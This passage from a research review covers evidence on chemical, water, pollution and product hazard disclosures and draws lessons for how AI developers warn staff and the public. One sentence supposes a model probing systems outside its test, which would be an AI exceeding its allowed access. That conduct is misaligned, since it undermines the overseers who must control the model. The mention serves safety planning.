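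Adding up such differences for every year and both groups of industries gives 107,569 fewer cases. Attributing the whole decline in chemical injuries to the standard gives 459,395, but Oleinick considers that too high because other factors, including OSHA inspections, also reduced injuries. A stricter method, which he rejected as too conservative, gave between 42,230 and 86,009.

The result is consistent with OSHA's prediction but doesn't confirm it. Usable national data begin in 1992, after the standard had reached every industry, so Oleinick could not compare injury rates before and after it took effect. Chemical injuries may already have been falling faster than others before then. Anything else that made chemical work in particular safer, such as better ventilation, other regulations or fear of lawsuits, would produce the same pattern. A change over time in how completely employers reported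 chemical injuries would too, and Oleinick found no good data on that. His figures also leave out diseases such as cancer that appear decades after exposure, and they don't show who acted on the information.

### Workers' precautions and employers' purchases

The standard could have reduced injuries because workers took more care or because employers replaced dangerous products. There is better evidence for the second explanation. GAO asked employers about such replacements in 1990 and 1991 and published the answers in a 1992 briefing report. According to Oleinick, the report found that 29 per cent had substituted less hazardous chemicals. Fagotto and Fung cite the same report but put the share at one-third, and add that 56 per cent of employers saw a "great" or "very great" improvement in the information available to them. Employers were describing their own conduct, and a firm that had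 replaced a single cleaning fluid could truthfully say yes. Still, the share is high for a rule that only required employers to pass on information.

OSHA likewise reports that many employers compare data sheets before buying a chemical. It considers this one of the sheets' most important uses because it prevents the exposure altogether.

Data on factory emissions support the same conclusion. Oleinick compared ten carcinogens whose labels had to carry a cancer warning with twelve other highly toxic chemicals whose labels did not. Between 1988 and 2009, releases of seven of the ten carcinogens fell substantially, mostly to a tenth of their earlier level or less. Releases of only one of the other twelve fell that far. Some factories must have contained the carcinogens better instead of replacing them, since industry used more chloroform, for example, while releasing much less. Besides the labels,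 these factories were under pressure from requirements to report their releases publicly and from EPA rules on most of the chemicals in both groups.

Workers themselves seem to make less effective use of the data sheets. Fagotto and Fung found that workers tend to consult them only after someone has fallen ill or been injured. By then, the sheets can help with treatment and compensation but cannot prevent the harm. Disclosure also has a limited effect on what employers buy, because many will switch to a safer product only if it does not cost much more.

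### Letters to workers who had already been exposed

In some programmes, officials have written to individual workers to tell them that their own past exposure had raised their risk of disease, whereas a data sheet describes a chemical's dangers to anyone who handles it. The best-documented programme concerned beta-naphthylamine, a dye chemical that causes bladder cancer. The Augusta Chemical Company in Georgia made it until 1972, by which time more than 1,000 people had probably worked with it. Most were low-paid, non-union African-American men, and nobody had warned them. Between 1980 and 1984 NIOSH sent them letters, offered free screening and wrote to 900 local doctors.

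Most of the men who got a letter came for screening, although published counts differ. *Long-Term Impact of Worker Notification* (Needleman and Connally, 2003) reports 1,094 letters and 655 men screened, or 60 per cent. *The Case for Worker Notification* (Ringen) reports 749 participants among 849 men notified, or 88 per cent. Much of the gap arises because the first count includes 245 letters that the post office returned as undeliverable. The two accounts also differ on how many men took part, but even 655 is 77 per cent of the 849 whose letters arrived. A similar programme in Pennsylvania enrolled 262 of 366 surviving former workers of the Drake Chemical Company (Marsh, Leviton and colleagues, 1991, *Drake Chemical Workers' Health Registry Study*).

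Few warnings work as well as the one in Augusta, and the letter was only part of the reason. The screening was free, most men could get it locally, and over 50 newspaper articles covered the programme. When Needleman and Connally interviewed 70 of the screened men more than a decade later, a third could not remember the letter as a separate event. Augusta is therefore a poor guide to how many people act on a mailing alone. NIOSH's later notifications usually have not included screening. *Workers' response to risk notification* (Boal, Friedland and Schulte, 1995) describes seven of these notifications, through which NIOSH sent study results to 15,958 workers.

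Turnout was good at first, but by the time of the interviews most of the 70 men had stopped getting the annual screening that NIOSH had advised. The free programme had ended in 1984, and the men could not understand why NIOSH had dropped it. Needleman and Connally recommend periodic reminders whenever a notice asks people to keep doing something for years. Their sample included only men who had initially come for screening, so the rest of the workforce probably did no better.

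Needleman and Connally count 167 workers who also sued, about one for every six or seven letters, though some sued before the letters went out. They claimed about $330 million in total. The company settled 120 of the cases for around $500,000 altogether, by Ringen's estimate, or about $4,200 each. The others failed because the legal time limit had passed.

There is less evidence that workers changed their habits. *Effects of informing workers of their health risks from exposure to toxic materials* (Houts and McDougall, 1988) compared 133 workers who had learned of a risk from toxic materials with 137 in similar conditions who had not. Smoking rates did not differ significantly, but the groups were small, so the study rules out a dramatic effect on smoking without ruling out a useful one. If 40 per cent of the uninformed workers smoked (an assumed figure), a study of this size would more likely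 than not miss a real difference of less than about 12 percentage points.

The Augusta plant had stopped making the chemical eight years before the letters, so leaving the job would not have undone the workers' exposure. An earlier warning might have kept some people away from such work. ProPublica reports that a man with bladder cancer who had worked at a Goodyear plant in Niagara Falls testified in 2021 that he would never have worked there if someone had told him the risk on his first day. He said this after he became ill, and workers who hear of a risk while they still need the wage may decide differently.

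Researchers found little sign of the harm to mental health that officials and employers had feared from such news. Houts and McDougall found no significant difference in mental health between their two groups, although the informed workers reported more health problems. Ringen reported that psychological studies of the workers in Augusta found no adverse effects. But Needleman and Connally found that almost half of the men they interviewed still often thought about the chemical and bladder cancer, and that about a third thought about them almost all the time. Even so, 96 per cent were glad that NIOSH had told them.

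### The dispute over a national notification law

In 1987 Congress considered a bill to set up a national system for finding, notifying and helping workers at high risk of occupational disease. The House passed it on 15 October, but senators filibustered it at length, and its supporters had to try again in 1989. Ringen, who supported the bill and had worked on the Augusta project, lists its opponents' main objections and replies to each.

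Opponents argued that notification had no medical benefit, and cited lung cancer, for which doctors could do little. Ringen replied that the bill also covered diseases with good treatments, and that workers had a right to the information whether or not it improved their health. His first point holds for bladder cancer but would not hold for every disease. Opponents also claimed that the bill duplicated the Hazard Communication Standard. Ringen's answer to this was stronger. The standard only informs people about chemicals in their present workplace, so it doesn't inform retired workers, those who have changed jobs, or relatives who breathed in dust from work clothes.

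Estimates of the bill's cost were as high as $53 billion. Ringen pointed to a union of industrial pattern makers that had set up its own programme for 12,000 members at about $10 each, plus $130 to $240 per medical examination. He also argued that occupational disability already cost the country about a trillion dollars. That figure is less useful because notification could prevent only part of the disability, and he did not estimate how much.

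The Justice Department feared that notified workers would sue the government. Lawsuits were common in Augusta, but Ringen knew of only two among 1,200 glass workers whose employer and union had jointly set up an asbestos programme, and of none among the pattern makers. He concluded that workers sue when nobody has organised help for them. He may be right, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The glass workers and pattern makers had unions, and the Augusta men had more reason to sue because they had been exposed to a potent carcinogen for years without any warning.

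The last objection was that notification would harm the workers. They seem to have coped well with the news, but Ringen acknowledges that some in Augusta faced discrimination from employers and in financial dealings as a result.

### When the danger is to someone else

The Augusta screening was free, took little time and benefited the person who went. An engineer who raises an alarm about her company's model mostly protects strangers, so the high turnout in Augusta is weak evidence of how many of a developer's employees would act on a warning.

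The training studies are more relevant, because people can learn a safe routine regardless of whom it protects. A developer could train staff to stop a test when a model starts probing systems outside the test, and to report what happened. Such training should work best where managers visibly support it. But the studies measured practices that the employer wanted, so they don't show whether employees would refuse an assignment or go to a regulator against their managers' wishes.

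The evidence on employers' purchases suggests that detailed information should go to whoever can remove the hazard. In a chemical plant, that is often the person who chooses the solvent. At an AI developer, it may be the few people who decide whether to run a model internally and how much access to give it. Employers were reluctant to pay much more for a safer chemical, which is a reason to expect AI developers to be reluctant to adopt a safeguard that would delay a valuable model.

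Fear of upsetting staff is a weak reason to keep them uninformed, given how the chemical workers responded. But those studies measured people's worry about their own health, and someone who has helped build a dangerous system may feel guilt instead.

OSHA describes an accident at a Georgia-Pacific mill in Alabama that is closer to the engineer's position. The mill used sodium hydrosulfide, and the data sheet correctly warned that the chemical gives off poisonous gas on contact with acid and that large spills must not enter the sewers. Some of it drained into a sewer to which the mill was adding acid, and the gas killed two contractors who were there for a construction project. Federal investigators found that the mill had not required workers in that area to have detailed safety training about the gas. The contractors' safety depended on whether other people at the mill knew how to act on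 the warning.

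## What households and companies did after public hazard disclosures

Households have responded strongly to public warnings about their water supply when they could get water elsewhere. Companies and utilities have often changed their behaviour even where there is little sign that the public responded, although one of the best-known results has not held up.

### Wells and bottled water

Arsenic in water has no taste or smell, so a family in rural Bangladesh cannot tell whether its well is safe without a test. Madajewicz and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, ran a door-to-door campaign that told each household the arsenic level in its own well. Learning that its water was unsafe raised the probability that a household changed wells within a year by 37 percentage points. Households that changed wells spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before.

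The design is fairly convincing. Arsenic levels were unrelated to household characteristics, so families with unsafe wells were otherwise much like families with safe ones. Households did not change their behaviour without a result for their own well, so general news about arsenic was no substitute. The main limitation is that changing wells is not a measure of health. An effect of 0.37 also means that the news did not lead most households with unsafe water to change wells within a year.

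In 2008, Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues revisited a random selection of households that researchers had interviewed in 2005, after a national testing campaign. Most of the households that had switched wells earlier had kept to the change, and new switching had doubled the share that had switched. A family with a good well nearby can keep using it without anyone's help, but the men in Augusta mostly stopped going for screening once the free programme ended.

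Bangladesh's labelling system marks safe wells green and unsafe ones red. J-PAL's *Belief Formation of Risks of Arsenic in Bangladesh*, a summary from a network of poverty researchers, describes a drawback of using only two colours. A family with no green well nearby may keep using a very contaminated red well when it could switch to a less contaminated one, even though any reduction in arsenic is good for health.

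Explaining the risk more fully did not lead more households to switch wells in a randomised trial, *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication*. Researchers urged one group of villages to find water below the national arsenic limit and told a second group that lower arsenic is always safer, whatever the limit. Households in the second group switched slightly less often. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was precise enough to rule out a large benefit from the fuller message. Perhaps these families already understood enough and lacked a better well within walking distance, though the trial does not establish that.

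Graff Zivin, Neidell and Schlenker (2011), in *Water Quality Violations and Avoidance Behavior*, matched sales at a national US grocery chain with violations of drinking-water standards. Bottled water sales rose by 22 per cent after violations involving microorganisms and by 17 per cent after those involving elements and chemicals.

These percentages don't show how many people protected themselves. A 22 per cent rise could come from a few families who gave up tap water entirely or from many who bought one extra bottle. The receipts also leave out anyone who boiled tap water or shopped elsewhere. The researchers put the cost of this avoidance at roughly $60 million for violations nationwide in 2005. According to *Detecting community response to water quality violations using bottled water sales*, violations affected between 9 million and 45 million people in each of 34 years. Spread over that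 many people, $60 million is between $1.30 and $6.70 each, so the typical response was probably small.

Timing also matters, since a notice that arrives months later comes after the family has drunk the water. Michelle Marcus, an economist at Vanderbilt University, found that households bought noticeably more bottled water only when they were notified of a violation immediately, according to Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions*.

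An AI warning as useful as a well test would tell a hospital that its own browser was vulnerable and that an update was available. OpenAI's first notice about Astra gave no example of what the model could break into, so it was more like the general news about arsenic.

### Homes near factories

People who live beside a factory can reduce their exposure to its pollution only by moving away or campaigning for cuts, and both are expensive. Since the late 1980s they have been able to look up the factory's emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory, and newspapers have often published the figures. If buyers cared about this information, house prices near heavy polluters should have fallen when it was published and risen again when emissions fell.

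Bui and Mayer (2002), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, looked for this pattern in Massachusetts. They used zip-code price indexes built from repeated sales of the same houses, so that lasting differences between neighbourhoods would not distort the comparison. The first publication of the data had no significant effect on prices. Neither did later reductions in emissions, even in places where many people read newspapers. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than half a per cent in house prices after an unusually large fall in emissions.

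This design could miss a fall in prices limited to the streets beside a plant, because it uses averages for whole postal codes, which may contain thousands of homes. Residents may also have already known about the pollution, though Bui and Mayer tried several ways of accounting for that and got the same result.

Other researchers did find an effect. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2003), in *Information Regulation*, report that predicted house prices fell when the new pollution data came out. *Toxic Assets* examines a 1998 change that required power plants and some other industries to start reporting. Reported pollution jumped in the areas around them, and median house prices there fell by 2 to 3 per cent. The response may have been larger because the later data told people more that they did not already know.

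Even a clear fall in house prices would be weak evidence that disclosure protected people, because when a worried owner sells at a discount, the buyer is exposed to the same polluted air. House prices show whether people noticed the information, and in Massachusetts there is little sign that they did.

Bui and Mayer also explain why neighbours may fail to put pressure on a plant. Most of them have to care about the pollution, organising has to take little money or effort, and enough people have to join instead of leaving the work to others. Some may depend on the plant for their wages. The plant's owners lose nothing when nearby homes become cheaper, and may gain if they want land to expand.

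### Emissions and share prices

Reported toxic releases nevertheless fell by about 43 per cent in the inventory's first eleven years. The federal government treated this as proof that disclosure worked, but nobody had recorded these emissions systematically before the inventory began, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Other rules may also have contributed to the fall, such as the law Massachusetts passed in 1989 on reducing the use of toxic chemicals.

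Pressure from residents does not seem to explain the fall in emissions. In Massachusetts, Bui and Mayer found larger reductions where emissions had started high and where homes were expensive, but the reductions were unrelated to local political factors that should affect a community's ability or willingness to organise.

Investors may also put pressure on companies. Researchers test for this with event studies, which compare a company's share price on the day of some news with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

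Together, these two results make it plausible that publishing emissions data leads to cleaner factories through investors' reactions, even if no neighbours read the data. But investors may have been predicting lawsuits and clean-up bills, in which case disclosure worked only because other laws made pollution expensive. The companies that lost most may also have been the dirtiest, with the most easy reductions still to make. The companies also reported the emissions figures themselves.

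### Water suppliers that had to publish their violations

Drinking water offers a better test because the disclosure rules depend on the supplier's size. Since 1998, American water systems that serve year-round residents have had to produce an annual report of any violations. Systems with up to 500 customers need only provide it on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those with 10,000 or more must mail it to customers, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

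The first study of this rule, by Bennear and Olmstead in 2008, covered only Massachusetts. They estimated that the duty to mail reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and cut violations of health standards somewhat more. The study's main weakness was the small number of suppliers in each size group. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) repeated the exercise for the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, following 46,900 systems from 1990 to 2001. They paired systems above each size threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed.

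At the 500-customer threshold, the average number of health violations per system per year fell by 0.023 after 1998 among systems that had to publish. It rose by about 0.016 among the matched systems that did not. The effect of publication is the difference between the two changes:

−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039

The publishing systems had averaged 0.127 violations a year beforehand, so this is a fall of about 31 per cent. The full model, which also adjusts for system size and trends in each state, gives about 33 per cent. The improvement lasted for at least the four years the data cover.

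Nationally, most of the benefit came from the requirement to publish the report. Mailing it to every home made little reliable difference beyond that. This changes how one should read the Massachusetts result, which seemed to show the value of delivering the report to customers.

Baker and colleagues think publication most likely worked by changing how the suppliers operated. The suppliers already knew about their violations and had been reporting them to EPA for years, but having to list them every year for the public may have made managers pay more attention. The researchers had no data on what happened inside the systems. Fear of losing customers is a less likely explanation, because nearly every supplier has a local monopoly, and a switch to bottled water would barely reduce demand, since drinking accounts for only a few per cent of household use. Political pressure also seems less likely,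 because suppliers in richer, better-educated or more Democratic counties did not respond more strongly.

This result is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a document can improve its publisher's conduct even if few people read it. The comparison with a system card is imperfect, however, because a water supplier has to admit that it exceeded a legal limit, which is embarrassing and hard to dispute, whereas OpenAI rated Astra against a framework it wrote itself.

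### Naming employers who broke safety rules

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with serious safety violations. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that the releases covered fines of at least $40,000 and went to local media and trade publications. The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because an employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release.

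Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to show that after OSHA named a workplace in a press release, neighbouring workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Talking Biz News puts the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent.

The main weakness is that OSHA sees violations only at workplaces it inspects. If a press release also changes which workplaces are inspected, perhaps by prompting workers to complain, the sites inspected before and after it may not be comparable. Johnson sets out the problem formally in an appendix. The fall in injuries eases this concern because it suggests that conditions improved as well as inspection results.

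Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers seldom read data sheets in time to prevent an injury, but disclosure may also work through employers, who may improve conditions because workers could react, even if they never do. The effect may weaken where the threat of a reaction is less credible, and the American Economic Association's account of the study mentions the decline of unions and local newspapers.

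### Warnings on Californian products

California's Proposition 65 has led to too many warnings about chemicals. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, joke that newcomers might think they had "crossed into treacherous terrain", because warnings hang in shops and public garages everywhere. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* gives baked goods, imitation leather jackets and Disneyland as examples of where the warnings appear.

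The law encourages this excess. It penalises a business for omitting a necessary warning but sets no comparable penalty for an unnecessary one, so a cautious company will put up a sign whenever it is in doubt. The California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, complains that "bounty hunter" plaintiffs have made the problem worse.

As a result, the warning gives shoppers little information. Suppose that 100 products carry the same label but only five contain enough of a chemical to be worth avoiding (invented figures). A shopper who obeys every label gives up 95 acceptable products to avoid those five, and one who ignores the labels is exposed to the five. The label doesn't help either shopper tell which five to avoid.

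Manufacturers have a stronger reason to pay attention, since few want to sell a product labelled as a cause of cancer. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) draws on interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Of these, 78 per cent said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 81 per cent consulted the state's list when choosing ingredients, and 63 per cent said the law also led to changes in products sold outside California.

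These are opinions from about 25 people in the first case, not a count of products. Newser described the 78 per cent as businesses that had reformulated their own products, a stronger claim than the institute made. The interviews also can't show how much of the effect came from the label and how much from the lawsuits behind it. A voluntary warning without the threat of a lawsuit might have done much less.

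If companies removed these chemicals, people's bodies should contain less of them. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, using a national health survey that measures chemicals in blood and urine. They examined 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California listed 11 of them during that period, so the researchers could compare levels of those 11 before and after the listing, inside and outside the state.

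Levels of most chemicals fell, but they generally fell whether or not California had listed them. The change in Californians did not differ significantly from the change in other Americans for any of the 11 chemicals. This is evidence against the idea that Californians avoided labelled products. It is weaker evidence about manufacturers, who usually sell one formula across the country. If California's list led a company to change a plastic bottle, the rest of the country got the new bottle too, so the comparison group also benefited from the law.

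The study therefore cannot show how much of the decline the law caused. Levels of some unlisted chemicals also fell, including the preservatives methyl and propyl paraben, which consumer campaigns had targeted. Californians have lower levels of many chemicals linked to diesel exhaust, but Knox and colleagues credit this largely to the state's direct controls on diesel emissions. Silent Spring Institute discloses that settlements of Proposition 65 lawsuits funded part of the study.

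Levels of some unlisted chemicals rose after California listed similar ones. Median levels of bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and can linings, fell by 15 per cent between the last two survey rounds, after California listed it. Levels of its close relative bisphenol S, which was not on the list, rose by 20 per cent between the same rounds. Two rounds are limited evidence, but some phthalates, a family of plastics additives, show a similar pattern over a longer period. After California listed one of them in 2005, its level fell while that of an unlisted relative rose. The relative's median level increased by 240 per cent between 2001–2002 and 2015–2016. A company can truthfully say that it has removed a listed chemical and still expose its customers to a similar one.

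### Better figures without less danger

Substitution at least changes the product. A company can also improve its figures while changing nothing that matters to the people exposed. Suppose that a water supplier breaks a rule if more than 5 per cent of its samples contain bacteria. It takes 40 samples and finds bacteria in three, or 7.5 per cent. If it now takes another 21 samples at places where it expects clean water, and finds none there, the share becomes

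3 ÷ 61 = 4.9%

The violation has disappeared, and the water is exactly as it was.

This example is invented, but Bennear and colleagues found in 2009 that public water systems in Massachusetts sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations. They spent a year collecting the necessary paper records from state offices. Baker and colleagues could not do the same for more than 46,000 systems, so some of the 33 per cent improvement they found may reflect violations that suppliers avoided detecting. Disinfectant kills bacteria but also creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could also have reduced one kind of violation by increasing the other. Baker and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it.

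Gaps in the records add to the doubt. Auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76 per cent of health violations to EPA, and about 16 per cent of failures to monitor or report. Random omissions would make a real effect harder to detect. But if violations were more likely to be left out for systems that had to publish, publishing would appear to reduce violations even if it had no effect.

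Companies can use similar manoeuvres with the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant that drops just below the reporting threshold for a chemical can stop reporting it while still releasing it. The totals are in pounds and add arsenic and mercury to much milder substances such as acetone, so a company could report a large reduction by cutting a fairly harmless chemical it releases in bulk, while still releasing the same small amount of a dangerous one. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone became, although these possibilities do not establish that the 43 per cent fall was merely a result of how releases were reported.

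When disclosure is voluntary, companies can leave things out. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often. But among those with an A, the best were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Diners therefore could not safely assume that a missing grade meant poor hygiene.

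### Restaurant grades and the case against mandatory disclosure

Restaurant grading was for years the favourite example of a disclosure that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene inspection grade (A, B or C) in the window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and 20 per cent fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. The Transparency Policy Project adds that revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003.

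The health result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the 20 per cent fall disappeared when they used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. An earlier version, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, describes hospital data from 1983 to 2009, compared with five years in the original study. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California, and as it faded, illness there would have fallen relative to the rest of the state even without grades.

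Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original comparison in their response, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They acknowledged that although hospital cases fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. That comparison matters most if a regional outbreak explains the fall. Los Angeles's grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would hide a real benefit, but without independent evidence of that, the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

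The reanalysis creates difficulties for both sides of the argument over mandatory disclosure. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider hold that mandatory disclosure has generally failed in every field where governments have tried it. They argue that each new notice looks cheap and sensible, but that people face too many to read and would struggle to use them in complicated decisions even if they did read them. According to *Fudging the Nudge*, they made an exception for restaurant grades and treated them as a model for something better. After the reanalysis, the grades, their best example of success, have no clear health benefit.

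Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had set out the main answer to this position in *Full Disclosure* (2007), where they argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions already made by both the people who receive the information and those who have to provide it. Families in Bangladesh fetch water every day, so they can use the result of a well test the same day. A manufacturer choosing ingredients can check them against California's list. Few people regularly make decisions that a list of factory emissions would help with.

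This account fits the evidence better than a general verdict of failure, but it doesn't fit every case. Buying a house is a decision people already make, usually with care, yet house prices in Massachusetts did not change in response to the emissions data. That may be because the figures appeared in government reports and newspapers rather than with the details of the house, but if such a reason can always be found afterwards, the account predicts little. The restaurant grades are a harder case. Customers saw them in the window as they decided where to eat, and both customers and restaurants responded. If illness did not fall, the grades are probably at fault, since they may not have measured what makes people ill.

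Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most convincing when they doubt that ordinary readers will act on disclosures. Their criticism is less convincing for the water reports and OSHA's press releases, where suppliers and employers made the improvements. A government that wants companies to change should care less about how many people read a disclosure than about whether the published figure reflects the danger and is hard to manipulate.

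| Hazard | Audience | Available action | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic in a household's own well | The household | Use another well nearby | Probability of changing wells up by 0.37 within a year |
| Contaminated tap water | Customers | Buy bottled water | Sales up 17 to 22% |
| Factory emissions in Massachusetts | Neighbours and house buyers | Move, campaign or pay less | No significant change in house prices |
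| Factory emissions nationally | Investors | Sell shares | Average loss of $4.1 million in market value on the first day |
| Breaches of drinking-water standards | Customers and the supplier's own managers | Improve treatment | Health violations down about 33% |
| Safety violations at a named employer | Other employers and their workers | Correct hazards | Compliance up 73%, with fewer injuries |
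| Listed chemicals in products | Shoppers and manufacturers | Avoid or reformulate the product | Bisphenol A down 15%, its substitute up 20%; cause uncertain |
| Poor restaurant hygiene | Diners and restaurants | Eat elsewhere or clean up | A grades up from 58 to 83%; no reliable fall in illness |

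## Psychological barriers between knowing and acting

Some of the Bangladeshi families who kept drinking from an unsafe well may have had no better one within walking distance. But people also fail to act on warnings when a remedy is cheap and nearby. Some avoid hearing the warning. Others hear it but assume it applies to someone else, become frightened and see nothing useful to do, or wait for a colleague to act first. Most of the research on these reactions comes from medicine and laboratory psychology, and there is little direct evidence about AI.

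### Choosing not to know

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and has no cure. The child of someone with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of developing it, and since 1993 a blood test has identified carriers almost with certainty. Few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that untested people at risk made retirement and other plans much as if they were free of the disease. Those who knew they had it planned quite differently, so the result would have been useful to the people who had not been tested.

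In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) define active avoidance as declining information that a person knows exists and would decline even if getting it took no money or time. This excludes anyone who has never heard of a system card or has no time to read one. The second condition is needed because someone who skips an expensive medical test may be put off by the price, the possible result or both.

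Ganguly and Tasoff, in a study that Golman and colleagues review, offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses and made them give up $10 if they didn't want to learn a result, so that price could not explain avoidance. Five per cent gave up the money to avoid their result for the milder virus, and 16 per cent did so for the one that most of them considered more serious. So dread increases avoidance, but most people still accepted the result. Similarly, in a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18 per cent of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23 per cent, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said that they were afraid of it.

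People can also hear a warning and avoid taking it in. In a 1967 experiment, smokers and non-smokers listened to recorded speeches through static, which they could briefly clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed it. In another study, people read a legal case file and were paid to predict the judge's decision accurately. Those who knew before reading which side they would represent made far more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards. An engineer may read her employer's risk assessment with a similar bias, because she already knows which side she is on.

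The studies of medical tests concern danger to oneself. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people use ignorance to avoid a moral choice. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When they could see these figures, 74 per cent chose the equal split. Another group knew their own payments but not the stranger's, which they could reveal for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click. Among those whose hidden figures were the same as the first group's, only 38 per cent chose the equal split. The two percentages are rough because they come from 19 and 16 people. Still, the experiment resembles an AI developer's situation more closely than a herpes test does. An engineer who suspects that her model could attack hospitals can avoid deciding what to do about it by not reading that chapter of the system card.

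Avoiding information is not always a mistake. Golman and colleagues point out that people at risk of a genetic disease who don't get tested may live happily until symptoms appear, and that investors who don't look at their losses may be less likely to sell in a panic. A citizen who can do nothing about an unreleased model probably loses little by skipping the news about it, but if an engineer whose work affects hospital patients skips it, the patients bear the risk.

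### Believing that the danger is for other people

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience various events. On average they rated themselves more likely to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Weinstein called this pattern unrealistic optimism, since they could not all be right. In a later survey of the general public, he found this optimism strongest for hazards that people had not experienced, thought rare and believed they could prevent by their own efforts. People also tended to assume that if a problem hadn't appeared yet, it never would.

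Such surveys can exaggerate the bias, because most people may really be safer than average. Suppose that in a group of 100, ten people each have a 41 per cent chance of falling for a scam and the other 90 each have a 1 per cent chance. The average is

(10 × 41% + 90 × 1%) ÷ 100 = 5%

Ninety people can then truthfully say that their risk is below average. To show that an individual is too optimistic, a researcher needs a measure of that person's actual risk, such as whether she clicks on a fake phishing email.

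Weinstein's findings suggest that optimism would matter most for AI hazards that strike people one at a time. Few people have received a call in a cloned version of a relative's voice, and most probably think they would notice the fake. Optimism matters less for a shared harm such as an attack on a power grid. Staff at an AI company could show a similar optimism if they accept that frontier models are dangerous but believe their employer handles them more carefully than its rivals do. They might be correct, but staff at every company might believe this about their own employer.

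### A large threat with no obvious response

A warning can also fail because it frightens people without giving them anything to do. The communication researcher Kim Witte set out this idea in 1992 in her extended parallel process model. In the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat seems small, she gives it no more thought. If it seems large, she becomes afraid and judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she is confident of both, she acts against the danger. Otherwise she tries to reduce her fear instead, perhaps by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who sees a frightening advertisement, doubts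 that he can stop texting, and persuades himself that he can text safely.

The model implies that a more alarming warning should produce more denial when people see no workable response. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled earlier experiments and found this pattern. Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by describing what will happen to them if they ignore the advice. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they were paired with high-efficacy messages, and provoked the most defensive reactions when they were paired with low-efficacy ones.

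Larger meta-analyses show how much difference a warning makes. Researchers usually report it as d, the gap between the average scores of the people who got the message and those who did not, divided by the typical spread of scores. To turn d into numbers of people, suppose that willingness to act follows a bell curve and that everyone above some point on the curve acts. If a share p would act without the message, the share who act with it is

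Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table applies this formula to the results of Sheeran, Harris and Epton, in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014).

| What the experiments raised | Outcome | d | Out of 100, if 50 would act anyway | Out of 100, if 10 would act anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
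| Sense of risk, in all experiments | Intention | 0.31 | 62 | 17 |
| Sense of risk, in all experiments | Behaviour | 0.23 | 59 | 15 |
| Sense of risk and both kinds of efficacy | Intention | 0.98 | 84 | 38 |
| Sense of risk and both kinds of efficacy | Behaviour | 0.45 | 67 | 20 |

Making people feel more at risk led about five more people in 100 to act when few would have acted otherwise. Also raising their sense of efficacy roughly doubled the effect on behaviour and increased the effect on intentions even more. Surveys that measure only what people plan to do will therefore overstate how much a warning changes behaviour. The figures for the combined approach come from few experiments, seven by one later count.

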